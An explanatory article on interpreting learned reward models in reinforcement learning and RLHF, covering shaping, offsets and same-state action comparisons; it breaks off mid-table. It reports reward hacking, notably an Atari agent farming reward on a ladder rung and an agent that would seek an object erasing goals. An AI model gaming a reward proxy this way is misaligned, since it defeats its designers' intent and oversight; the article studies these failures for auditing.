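# Reading a learned reward function by comparing actions in the same state

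## What a learned reward function is and why people inspect it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total score. The score for a single step is the reward, and the function that computes it is the reward function. A programmer can write this function by hand for chess or a video game, but it is far from clear how to write one for answering a question helpfully. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives two other examples of this difficulty, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. In such cases, engineers fit a reward function to data about human behaviour or judgments and train the agent with the fitted function, which is called a learned reward function or reward model.

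A reward model is a stand-in for what people want, and it may be a poor one, so people who want to know what an agent will learn to pursue have reason to inspect it directly. Single scores are less informative than they seem, so it is better to look at how the model ranks the actions available to the agent in the same state.

### States, actions and long-run value

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a next state s'. This move, called a transition, may involve chance, so the process includes a probability p(s'|s,a) for each possible next state. "Markov" means these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a thermostat as an example: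 the state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

The agent has to maximise the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the shorter route gives the higher return. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step.

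Three quantities describe how good things are under a given policy:

V(s) = the expected return from starting in s and following π

Q(s,a) = the expected return from starting in s, taking a, and following π from then on

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V is the state value, Q is the action value and A is the advantage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains them using chess. The state value rates a position given how the player usually plays, the action value rates the position plus a particular next move, and the advantage is how much better that move is than the player's usual play. The advantage averages to zero over the policy's own choices. In every state, an optimal policy has a state value at least as high as any other policy's and picks an action with the highest action value.

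A short equation ties action value to reward:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (the expected V of the next state)

The first term is what the action pays at once and the second is what it leads to, and the two can point in opposite directions. Take an agent at a junction, J. Turning left pays nothing and leads to a place G, where the only available move pays 10 and ends the episode. Turning right pays 1 and leads to D, where the only move pays nothing and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9:

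| State | Action | Immediate reward | Next state | Action value Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | left | 0 | G | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| J | right | 1 | D | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| G | only move | 10 | end | 10 |
| D | only move | 0 | end | 0 |

The reward gap between two actions is the difference in their immediate rewards, and the value gap is the difference in their action values. Subtracting right from left at J gives a reward gap of −1 and a value gap of +8. Someone who read only the rewards at J would predict a right turn, but a well-trained agent would turn left. An agent that chooses left or right with equal probability at J has a state value of 5 there, which gives left an advantage of +4 and right an advantage of −4. For an optimal agent, the state value is 9 and the advantages are 0 for left and −8 for right. These results depend on the discount factor γ. Q(left) is 10γ, so turning right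 is better for any γ below 0.1.

### What the reward depends on

The junction's reward function, r(s,a), gives one number for each action in each state. Other reward functions depend on the state alone, r(s), or on the whole transition, r(s,a,s'). The choice among these forms is partly a matter of convenience. Christiano and colleagues made reward a function of the observation and the action in their simulated robot tasks, and of the last four observations in their Atari games.

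The inputs to a reward function affect how actions can be compared. If reward depends only on the current state, the reward gap between any two actions in that state is always zero, and the actions differ only in where they lead. If reward depends on the transition, an action has a single reward only as an average over its possible outcomes, r(s,a) = Σ p(s'|s,a) r(s,a,s'). This average depends on the environment's dynamics. For example, if crossing an icy bridge gives a reward of 10 on arrival and 0 after a slip, and the agent slips one time in five, then r(s,a) is 8. If the bridge is salted and the agent slips less often, the average is no longer 8, but the two transition rewards are still correct.

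### Learning a reward from demonstrations

One way to obtain a reward function is inverse reinforcement learning, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented early algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Given recordings of human driving, for instance, such an algorithm estimates how much weight drivers put on speed, distance to other cars and other factors.

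Real experts are not perfectly consistent, so later methods assume only that better behaviour is more likely. In the maximum-entropy version, which Yu, Wan and colleagues describe in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the probability of a whole trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions) is

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Learning consists of adjusting the reward function until the observed trajectories become probable. At the junction the two routes have undiscounted totals of 10 and 1, so the formula gives the left route a probability of about 0.9999. An observer who saw an expert turn left that reliably could infer a difference of about 9 between the routes, but could not tell how that 9 divides between J and what comes after it. Yu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for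 this kind of reason.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a many-jointed robot with an inhuman body, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. Christiano and colleagues based their 2017 method on such comparisons. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and a whole experiment used between half an hour and five hours of human time.

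To turn such answers into a reward function one needs a model of how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the probability of preferring i to j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing the strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), and dividing top and bottom by exp(rᵢ) yields

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

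where σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores enters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who wins. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of either choice, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%.

Training then minimises the loss

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

summed or averaged over all the comparisons. If the model scores the chosen option 3 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.05. If it has the pair the wrong way round by 3 points, the loss is about 3.05, and the correction to the scores is some twenty times stronger. Under the pure formula, mistakes by the human judge become vanishingly rare as the difference grows. People do slip, however, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

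For video clips, an option's score is the sum of the rewards inside the clip, so clip length matters. Suppose a judge compares clips from the junction using only this sum. If the clips stop after the turn, the totals are 1 for right and 0 for left, and the judge prefers right with probability 0.73. If the clips run to the end of the episode, the judge almost always prefers left. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people do not judge clips by the reward inside them.

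### Language reward models as a one-step choice

The reward models behind chatbots use the same loss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well on the reward model. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the standard set-up has no transitions, since a response does not determine the next prompt, and usually no discounting. Murphy classes this as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent sees a state and acts once.

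Because nothing follows the first step, Q(s,a) equals r(s,a). Two complete responses therefore cannot produce the conflict between immediate reward and long-run value that exists between left and right at the junction. The conflict can arise again if we treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action. The state is then the prompt plus the text so far, the reward is zero until the last token, and an unfinished response has a value that differs from its immediate reward. Conversations over several turns also have a longer horizon.

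A language reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, so it learns directly from comparisons of actions in the same state. Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips that generally began in different states, which they noted makes the answers harder to interpret.

The typical language reward model is a language model with one added layer that converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. Wu's survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) also covers reward models that write critiques and others that grade each step of reasoning.

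### Why look at the reward and not only at the agent

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that training an agent on a reward model is an ambiguous test of that model. If the agent behaves badly, the reward function may be wrong, or training may have failed to find a good policy for it. An agent that keeps turning right at the junction might have a reward model that badly undervalues G, or it might have tried the left turn too seldom to discover the reward of 10. These problems need different fixes, and looking up the learned reward at G would show which one it is. Jenner and Gleave (2022) add in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that training a policy in a complex environment takes a lot of computation, which makes it a slow way to compare several candidate rewards.

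In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) revisits, an agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge had to cross a ladder to get a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because the learned reward function gave reward for being on the top rung, a promising position, and the agent could collect that reward over and over. Someone watching might have concluded that the agent had not yet found the key, but more training would not have helped.

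An agent can also behave well when its learned reward function is wrong. Michaud and colleagues found that a reward function learned in a simple grid world gave a reward whenever no goal was visible, yet agents trained on it did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The agents' ordinary behaviour did not reveal this flaw, but Michaud and colleagues note that the agents would have headed straight for an object that erased the goals.

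Michaud and colleagues also argue that goals may be simpler than the means of reaching them. In an example they borrow from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but can predict where the car will end up. Michaud and colleagues expect that as agents become more capable, their policies will grow more complicated much faster than their objectives. This is plausible for the objectives themselves, but a learned copy of a simple objective need not be simple. Jenner and Gleave learned rewards from comparisons in small grid worlds with very simple true rewards, and the learned rewards still looked noisy after they applied a method for simplifying them.

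RLHF usually penalises a language model for drifting away from its starting point, so the finished chatbot reflects its original training and the size of the penalty as well as the reward model. Its behaviour alone therefore does not show what the reward model contributed. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) names the opacity of the learned reward as a key limitation of RLHF. Auditors also cannot assume that one reward model resembles another. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared ten of them and found stark differences in how they rank possible answers, even between models from the same developer. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the objective implicit in a chatbot that has already gone through RLHF, so that auditors can search that objective for signs of reward hacking,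 meaning high scores earned in ways the designers did not intend.

The oldest reason is that a reward function can stay useful when the environment changes. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also argues that a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless, while the reward still applies. Suppose roadworks at the junction swap the two roads, so that left now leads to D and right to G. The old policy of turning left now gets no reward. The old reward function still assigns 10 to G, so an agent retrained on it will turn right.

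That works because the junction's rewards are the true ones, but a reward inferred from behaviour may not be. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that there is no general guarantee of robust transfer to different dynamics, even when the difference is small. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which transfer succeeds, such as learning from at least two experts whose environments differ enough. The obstacle in both papers is that more than one reward function can explain an expert's behaviour.

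## Why the absolute number says little

Two reward functions can give very different numbers to the same action and still lead an agent to behave in the same way. They can also fit the training data equally well, and then more data of the same kind will never separate them. A reward function is partially identifiable when the data rule out many candidates but still leave a family of them. The basic reason is that, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, someone can have several different motives for doing the same thing.

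How much a number means depends on which changes to it would make no difference. The table lists five changes that matter for reading learned rewards. R is the original reward for a transition, R′ is the altered reward, and c is a constant.

| Change | Formula | What it preserves | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | R′ = c × R, with c above 0 | The ranking of all policies | None |
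| Constant shift | R′ = R + c | Optimal policies, and differences between clips of equal length | All episodes from a given state have the same length, or episodes never end |
| Per-state offset | R′ = R + c(s) | Reward gaps within each state | Optimal policies are only safe in general if the agent acts once |
| Potential shaping | R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Value gaps, advantages and optimal policies | Φ is zero at terminal states, and γ is the agent's own discount factor |
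| Moving reward between successor states | Any R′ with the same expected reward for each state and action | All action values | The transition probabilities stay the same |

Multiplying the junction's rewards by 100 changes the action values from 9 and 1 to 900 and 100. An optimal agent turns left whether the gap is 8 or 800. Scale does matter for an agent that is not purely maximising reward. RLHF also penalises the model for drifting from the starting model, so multiplying the reward by 100 has the same effect as dividing the penalty by 100.

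Adding a constant to every reward removes any meaning zero might have had. Every episode at the junction lasts two steps, so adding 100 to each reward adds 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190 to both action values, which become 199 and 191. A score of −5 therefore can't be read as punishment, or +5 as praise, unless something else fixes the zero point.

A per-state offset lets the zero point differ from state to state. Adding 50 to the reward for both moves at J, and nothing elsewhere, does not change the difference between those two rewards. In a task with several steps, though, such offsets can change which policy is best, because the agent can head for states with high offsets. A language model that answers a single prompt cannot do this, because it does not choose the prompt.

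Reward can move between successor states only if the reward function depends on where the agent ends up. On the icy bridge, where one crossing in five ends in a slip, rewards of 10 for arrival and 0 for a slip average 8, and so do rewards of 5 for arrival and 20 for a slip. An agent on this bridge would behave the same way with either set, but a reader who saw 20 for a slip might conclude that slipping was the goal.

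### Shaping at the junction

Potential shaping is the least obvious of these changes. The potential Φ(s) works like a loan. The agent receives γΦ(s′) when it enters state s′ and repays Φ(s′) when it leaves. The repayment comes one step later, so discounting shrinks it to γΦ(s′) and the two amounts cancel. Over a whole episode the only term left is −Φ(s) for the state where the agent started, which is the same whatever action it took there:

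Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The state value falls by the same Φ(s), so the advantage does not change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove these identities for any policy in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They credit the original result about optimal policies to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999).

Take Φ(J) = 5, Φ(G) = 10 and Φ(D) = 0, with zero at the end of the episode and γ = 0.9 as before:

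| State | Action | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward | Shaped action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | left | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| J | right | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 | −4 |
| G | only move | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 | 0 |
| D | only move | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value gap between left and right is still 8, but almost everything else about the numbers has changed. The reward gap at J has gone from −1 to +8. The reward of 10 for leaving G, which looked like the point of the whole task, is now 0. (These potentials are also the state values of an agent that turns left or right at random, so the shaped rewards at J equal that agent's advantages.)

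Other potentials produce stranger rewards. With Φ(G) = −100 and zero everywhere else, the reward is −90 for turning left and 110 for leaving G. The action value of left is −90 + 0.9 × 110 = 9, the same as it was originally. The reward for turning left could be 0, 4 or −90, and an optimal agent would turn left in all three cases.

This equivalence holds only for the discount factor used in the shaping. Suppose an engineer trains one agent on the original rewards and another on the shaped rewards, both with γ = 0.05. With the original rewards, left is now worth 0.5 and right is worth 1, so the agent turns right. With the shaped rewards, left is worth 4 and right is worth −4, so the agent turns left.

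The form of the reward function also limits how much shaping is possible. The shaping term depends on the next state, so a reward function that takes only the current state as input usually cannot represent it. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the environment is deterministic and the reward depends on state and action, every potential is allowed, because the state and action together determine the next state. The junction meets both conditions.

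### What unlimited data would settle

Researchers have known about this ambiguity for as long as they have studied inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell described it in 2000 for an optimal expert and a reward that depends only on the state. Skalse and colleagues extended the analysis to many kinds of data and worked out what each kind leaves undetermined about the reward, even with infinite data. They assume that the environment is known and that the learning algorithm is right about how the data were generated.

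| Data, in unlimited supply | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choices of a noisy expert whose noise level is known | Potential shaping; moving reward between successor states |
| Exact returns of whole episodes | Shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state; rewards the agent can never reach |
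| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | At least the scale, and in some environments everything but the order and the zero point |

Optimal demonstrations are among the weakest sources on this list. A driver who always turns left at J shows that left is better but not by how much. Rewards of 0 for left, −0.001 for right and 0 afterwards would explain this behaviour, and so would changing the reward for right to −1,000,000. If the observer allows that the driver may have skipped some equally good options, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. Skalse and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that the expert takes each optimal action some of the time.

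Noisy experts are more informative because how often they make mistakes depends on the size of the value gap. In one standard model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × A(s,a)), where A is the advantage under an optimal policy and a higher β means fewer mistakes. At the junction, an expert with β = 0.5 turns left about 98% of the time. The log-odds of that choice are 4, and dividing by β gives the value gap of 8. But an observer who wrongly assumed β = 1 would infer a gap of 4. Even with the right β, the observer could not tell the original rewards (0, 1, 10, 0) from the shaped ones (4, −4, 0, 0), since both produce the same gap.

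According to the table, noisy comparisons of clips of any length fix the absolute reward of every transition that can happen, but the proof relies on an unusual comparison. The judge compares a one-step clip with an empty clip, whose return is zero by definition, so the log-odds of the answer give the reward of that step. In practice people compare two clips of about the same length, so their answers don't provide the zero point that the proof depends on.

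Error-free comparisons reveal less than noisy ones. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. A judge who never errs prefers winning to the safe action and the safe action to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10, so these preferences do not determine the best policy. A noisy judge's error rate could reveal the prize. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge would choose the safe action over a win about once in 8,100 comparisons for a prize of 9 and once in 60,000 for a prize of 11. No realistic dataset could measure that difference, and any real judge makes mistakes more often than that for other reasons. The theorems are therefore best read as upper limits on what the data can show.

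This kind of ambiguity is often harmless for training. Skalse and colleagues find that most of these data sources determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from, with error-free comparisons as the notable exception. But reward functions with the same optimal policy can differ in every value, so this finding doesn't help someone who reads the values directly.

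The protection also disappears when the environment changes. Suppose a reward learner is trained only on the icy bridge and learns rewards of −136 for arriving and 584 for slipping. These fit the icy bridge perfectly, because the average is 0.8 × (−136) + 0.2 × 584 = 8. After a road crew salts the bridge, the agent slips one time in twenty and the average falls to −100, while with the true rewards it rises to 9.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards that fit the original environment can be chosen to give any average in the new one, wherever the transition probabilities differ. Their proof needs rewards that depend on the successor state, so a function of state and action alone cannot fail in this particular way.

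### A free offset for every prompt

The Bradley–Terry loss for language reward models leaves one number per prompt undetermined, and a line of algebra shows why. Let r(x,y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any function of the prompt. Adding c(x) to every score gives r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x), and for two responses to the same prompt

r′(x,y₁) − r′(x,y₂) = r(x,y₁) + c(x) − r(x,y₂) − c(x) = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)

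The loss depends only on this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every pair. The offset could be 0 for a question about cooking and 1,000 for a question about tax, and no amount of same-prompt data would be evidence against it.

An offset would not affect the trained chatbot either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy in RLHF. That policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where β here is the weight of the drift penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. An offset multiplies the result for every response to the prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

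The size of a gap is a different matter, because the data do constrain it. If judges prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, the loss is lowest when

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = log(p / (1 − p))

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds of the preference, so a gap of 1.1 means that about 75% of judgments favor the higher-scoring response. Doubling all the scores would keep the ranking the same but raise the predicted share from 75% to 90%, which would fit the data worse. Bradley–Terry data can therefore be used to detect a change of scale that makes no difference to an optimal agent.

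The unit still depends on an assumption about human error. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula by assuming that each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's true score, and that the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference followed a standard normal distribution instead, a 75% preference would correspond to a gap of 0.67. A gap also measures how consistently people choose one response over another, not how much better it is. A small flaw that everybody notices can produce a larger gap than a serious one that divides opinion. And when all judges agree about a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the data put no upper limit on it.

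*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show how the free offset affects comparisons between prompts. A model scores the preferred and rejected responses at 101 and 100 for one prompt, and at 1 and 0 for another. Both pairs are in the right order, so the usual accuracy is 100%. But if one draws a preferred and a rejected response independently from the two prompts, the preferred one scores higher only three times in four, because the preferred response at 1 scores below the rejected response at 100.

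Their remedy is a penalty on the squared mean of each pair's scores, which pulls that mean towards zero. If the mean were exactly zero, both pairs in the example would become 0.5 and −0.5. This makes the scores easier to compare, but the zero is a convention, since a prompt with two excellent responses is pulled towards the same mean as a prompt with two terrible ones.

The lack of a fixed zero is a problem for anyone who wants to set a pass mark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry scores give no trustworthy threshold for separating good responses from bad ones. The model it proposes assigns probabilities to a fixed set of ratings. Some of the training data are labelled good, normal or bad, which ties parts of the rating scale to absolute quality. Adding these labels changed the model's average accuracy on four benchmarks by less than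 one point at every model size. This is unsurprising, because accuracy measured by comparing responses to the same prompt would not reflect a better zero point.

### Tying prompts together

One way to constrain the offsets is to have judges compare responses to different prompts. The difference in scores is then

r(x₁,y₁) + c(x₁) − r(x₂,y₂) − c(x₂)

and the offsets no longer cancel unless they are equal. If enough such comparisons link the prompts together, only a single constant for the whole model remains free.

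Sun and colleagues tested this kind of training in 2024 on two datasets with responses from six language models. Reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons were better at picking the best of 500 responses than models trained on 40,000 same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was greatest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality and shrank when they differed widely. Their explanation is that random pairs from different prompts tend to be further apart in quality, so annotators label more of them correctly. In one of their calculations, a tenfold increase in the variance of quality raises the share of correct labels from about 67% to 84%.

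This is good evidence that cross-prompt comparisons can improve rankings, but weaker evidence about offsets, because the offset doesn't affect which of 500 responses to one prompt is picked as best. The annotators were also simulated by an existing reward model, so that model's offsets were treated as correct. The simulation assumed that comparing a poem with a tax answer is no harder than comparing two poems that differ as much in quality, though human judges might well find it harder.

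Training on ratings is another way to determine the offset. If people rate each response and the reward model learns to predict the ratings, adding an arbitrary constant to all the scores for one prompt raises the error. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) split this error into two parts, one for differences between responses to the same prompt and one for the prompt's average. They then trained three versions of the same model. One learned the correct average rating of each prompt, one learned averages shuffled between prompts, and one had no target for the average.

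They tested the models on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled the responses to many prompts and kept the 30% that each model scored highest. At the larger of two model sizes, people had rated the responses selected by the model with correct averages 0.118 points higher than those selected by the model with no target. But the model with no target did slightly better on the usual accuracy test, which measures how well a model orders responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%).

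The offsets of ordinary reward models can carry some information about response quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six released models, three of which had learned from pairwise preferences, and subtracted from each score the model's average score on other responses to the same prompt. This cannot change how responses to the same prompt are ranked. On HelpSteer, it lowered the mean rating of the selected responses for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The original scores had selected responses with a mean rating of 3.20 to 3.33, while a random selection would have averaged 2.83. The ratings fell because the new selection included fewer responses from prompts with good responses and more from prompts with poor ones.

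The likely reason is that a single network scores all prompts. The loss permits any offset for each prompt, but what the network learns about good and bad responses to one prompt carries over to others, and some of it ends up in the offset, though it is hard to tell how much from the scores. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores, but about 0% of the variation in the human ratings. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. Some of that rise may reflect better responses, since the two datasets used different response sources and raters, but a reader cannot tell better responses from a higher offset by the scores alone.

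### When a constant changes behaviour

A constant shift is harmless at the junction because both routes take two steps. Now add a third action at J, "stop", which pays 0 and ends the episode at once. With the original rewards nobody would choose it. Then subtract 12 from every reward:

| Action at J | Steps | Original action value | Action value after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2 | 9 | −12 + 0.9 × (10 − 12) = −13.8 |
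| right | 2 | 1 | −11 + 0.9 × (0 − 12) = −21.8 |
| stop | 1 | 0 | −12 |

Stopping is now the best choice. The shift lowers the return by 12 for an episode of one step and by 12 + 0.9 × 12 = 22.8 for an episode of two, so it penalizes staying in the task. Any subtraction of more than 10 makes stopping better than turning left. The two routes of equal length still differ by 8, so someone who compared only left and right would see nothing wrong.

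A constant potential Φ = k gives a shaping term of γk − k, which is also constant. Adding a constant to every reward is therefore a form of shaping in a discounted task that never ends, and it cannot change the optimal policy. In a task that ends, Φ must be zero at the terminal state, so it cannot be a nonzero constant and the guarantee fails. The guarantee would hold again if 12 were still subtracted at every step forever after the episode ended. All three actions would then lose 12 / (1 − 0.9) = 120, and left would be best with −111.

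A shift can also have the opposite effect and keep an agent from finishing. Knox and colleagues describe a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to each reward makes every step worth +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal. Comparisons of equal-length clips cannot distinguish the two versions, because the shift adds the same amount to both clips. The training data therefore do not determine whether the agent should reach the goal.

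Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in grid worlds with episodes of varying length. The standard method performed extremely badly until they added a workaround, with both simulated and human preferences. They suggest this problem may be partly why researchers so often force all episodes to have the same length. Anyone who reads a learned reward for a task that can end early needs to find out how the training fixed the constant, because in such tasks the overall level of the rewards affects what the agent does.

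## How to compare actions in the same state

Every action in a state carries the same per-state offset, so subtracting one action's score from another's removes it. A full comparison has six steps:

1. Choose the states to examine.
2. List the actions open to the agent in each state, or sample some of them if there are too many to list.
3. Score each action. For a one-step choice the score is the reward, and for a sequence of choices it is the action value.
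4. Subtract a baseline, such as the score of a reference action.
5. Report the gap, the rank or, for a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, the implied probability of preference.
6. Repeat the scoring with several reward models trained separately on the same data, and see whether the gap is large compared with how much it varies among them.

The subtraction has to come before the comparison between models, because each model has its own offsets. Suppose three reward models score three responses to the same prompt:

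| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4.1 | 104.3 | −6.0 |
| Response B | 3.0 | 103.0 | −7.2 |
| Response C | 2.9 | 103.2 | −7.0 |
| Gap, A − B | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gap, B − C | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The three models' raw scores for A differ by more than 100, but all three score A about 1.2 higher than B, which implies that people would prefer A about 77% of the time. The gap between B and C averages −0.1 and changes sign from model to model, so it is best to report a tie. Even agreement on the sign is weak evidence when there are few models. If two responses are actually tied and each model is equally likely to score either one higher, three models will agree by chance one time in four, and five models one time in sixteen.

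A rank still holds if the scale of the scores is arbitrary, but it hides whether the winner is ahead by 0.01 or by 10. A percentage is worse, because it depends on where the scale puts zero. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a day that warms from 1°C to 11°C, which is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin. In the table, A beats B by 37% according to Model 1 and by about 1% according to Model 2, but both percentages are meaningless because the zero of each model's scale is arbitrary too.

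### Reward gap or value gap

The value gap between actions a and b is the reward gap plus a term for where the actions lead:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = r(s,a) − r(s,b) + γ × (expected V after a − expected V after b)

The last term is zero if the episode ends after the choice, if γ is zero, or if both actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. In these cases, the reward gap is enough to compare the actions. One example is comparing whole responses to a single prompt. Comparing actions in robot control, games, conversations over several turns, or choices of single tokens generally requires the value gap.

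Potential shaping shows why. When one subtracts the shaped rewards of two actions in the same state, the −Φ(s) in the shaping term cancels but the γΦ(s′) does not:

r′(s,a) − r′(s,b) = r(s,a) − r(s,b) + γ × (expected Φ after a − expected Φ after b)

If the two actions lead to different states, a suitable Φ can give the reward gap any size and either sign. For example, setting Φ(G) = 10 and Φ(D) = 0 moved the gap at the junction from −1 to 8.

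Shaping does not change the value gap between two actions in the same state, because it lowers the value of every action in that state by the same Φ(s), which cancels in the subtraction.

The reward gap can also stay the same while the best action changes. Take the original junction and subtract 20 from every reward at G. There is only one move at G, and its reward falls from 10 to −10. No reward gap changes in any state, but turning left now leads somewhere bad:

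| Reward function | Reward gap at J, left − right | Q(left) | Q(right) | Value gap | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 9 | 1 | 8 | left |
| Shaped, with Φ(J) = 5, Φ(G) = 10 | 8 | 4 | −4 | 8 | left |
| Offset of −20 at G | −1 | −9 | 1 | −10 | right |

Comparing only immediate rewards would show a big difference between the first two functions, which produce the same behaviour, and no difference between the first and the third, which produce opposite behaviour. Shaping with Φ(G) = 20 would also subtract 20 at G, but unlike a plain offset, it would add 18 to the reward for turning left. The action value of left would then be 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9, as before.

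### What action values cost

Looking up a reward takes one call to the reward function. Computing an action value also requires a policy for the later steps and a way to find out where the actions lead. If the transition probabilities are available and there are few enough states, one can solve the equations for V and Q directly. Otherwise, one can run rollouts, which means taking the action, following the policy to the end of the episode, adding up the discounted rewards, and averaging the totals over many attempts.

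The sign of the value gap at J can depend on the agent's policy, even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose G has a second move that gives no reward, and the agent has probability p of taking the move that gives 10. The action value of left is then 9p, so left is better for an optimal agent, which has p = 1, but right is better for any agent with p below 1/9. The comparison should use a policy trained on the reward to find out what training would eventually produce, or the agent's current policy to find out which way the next training step will push the agent.

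Rollouts are also noisy. If returns after each action have a standard deviation of 20 and the true gap is 1, one needs about 3,200 independent rollouts of each action for the gap to be twice its standard error. Using the same random events for both actions can reduce this number. If the policy is fixed, one can save the rollouts and rescore them with each reward model, so step 6 of the procedure needs no further runs in the environment.

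Training a neural network to predict action values takes less compute, but its errors may be larger than the gap between the actions' values. A prediction of 1,000 that is accurate to within 1% can be off by 10, which is more than the value gap at the junction. This problem is common in long tasks, where one action changes only a small part of the total return.

In *Relative Value Learning*, Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling train a network to predict the difference in value between two states instead of the value of each. Agents trained this way were competitive with a standard algorithm on 49 Atari games. At the junction, such a network would estimate V(G) − V(D) = 10, and the value gap would then be −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Because the method compares states, one still has to work out which state each action leads to and add the reward gap.

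### Choosing a baseline

Suppose the agent at J can again choose "stop". The action values of left, right and stop are then 9, 1 and 0, and three common baselines present them as follows:

| Baseline | left | right | stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference action (stop) | 9 | 1 | 0 |
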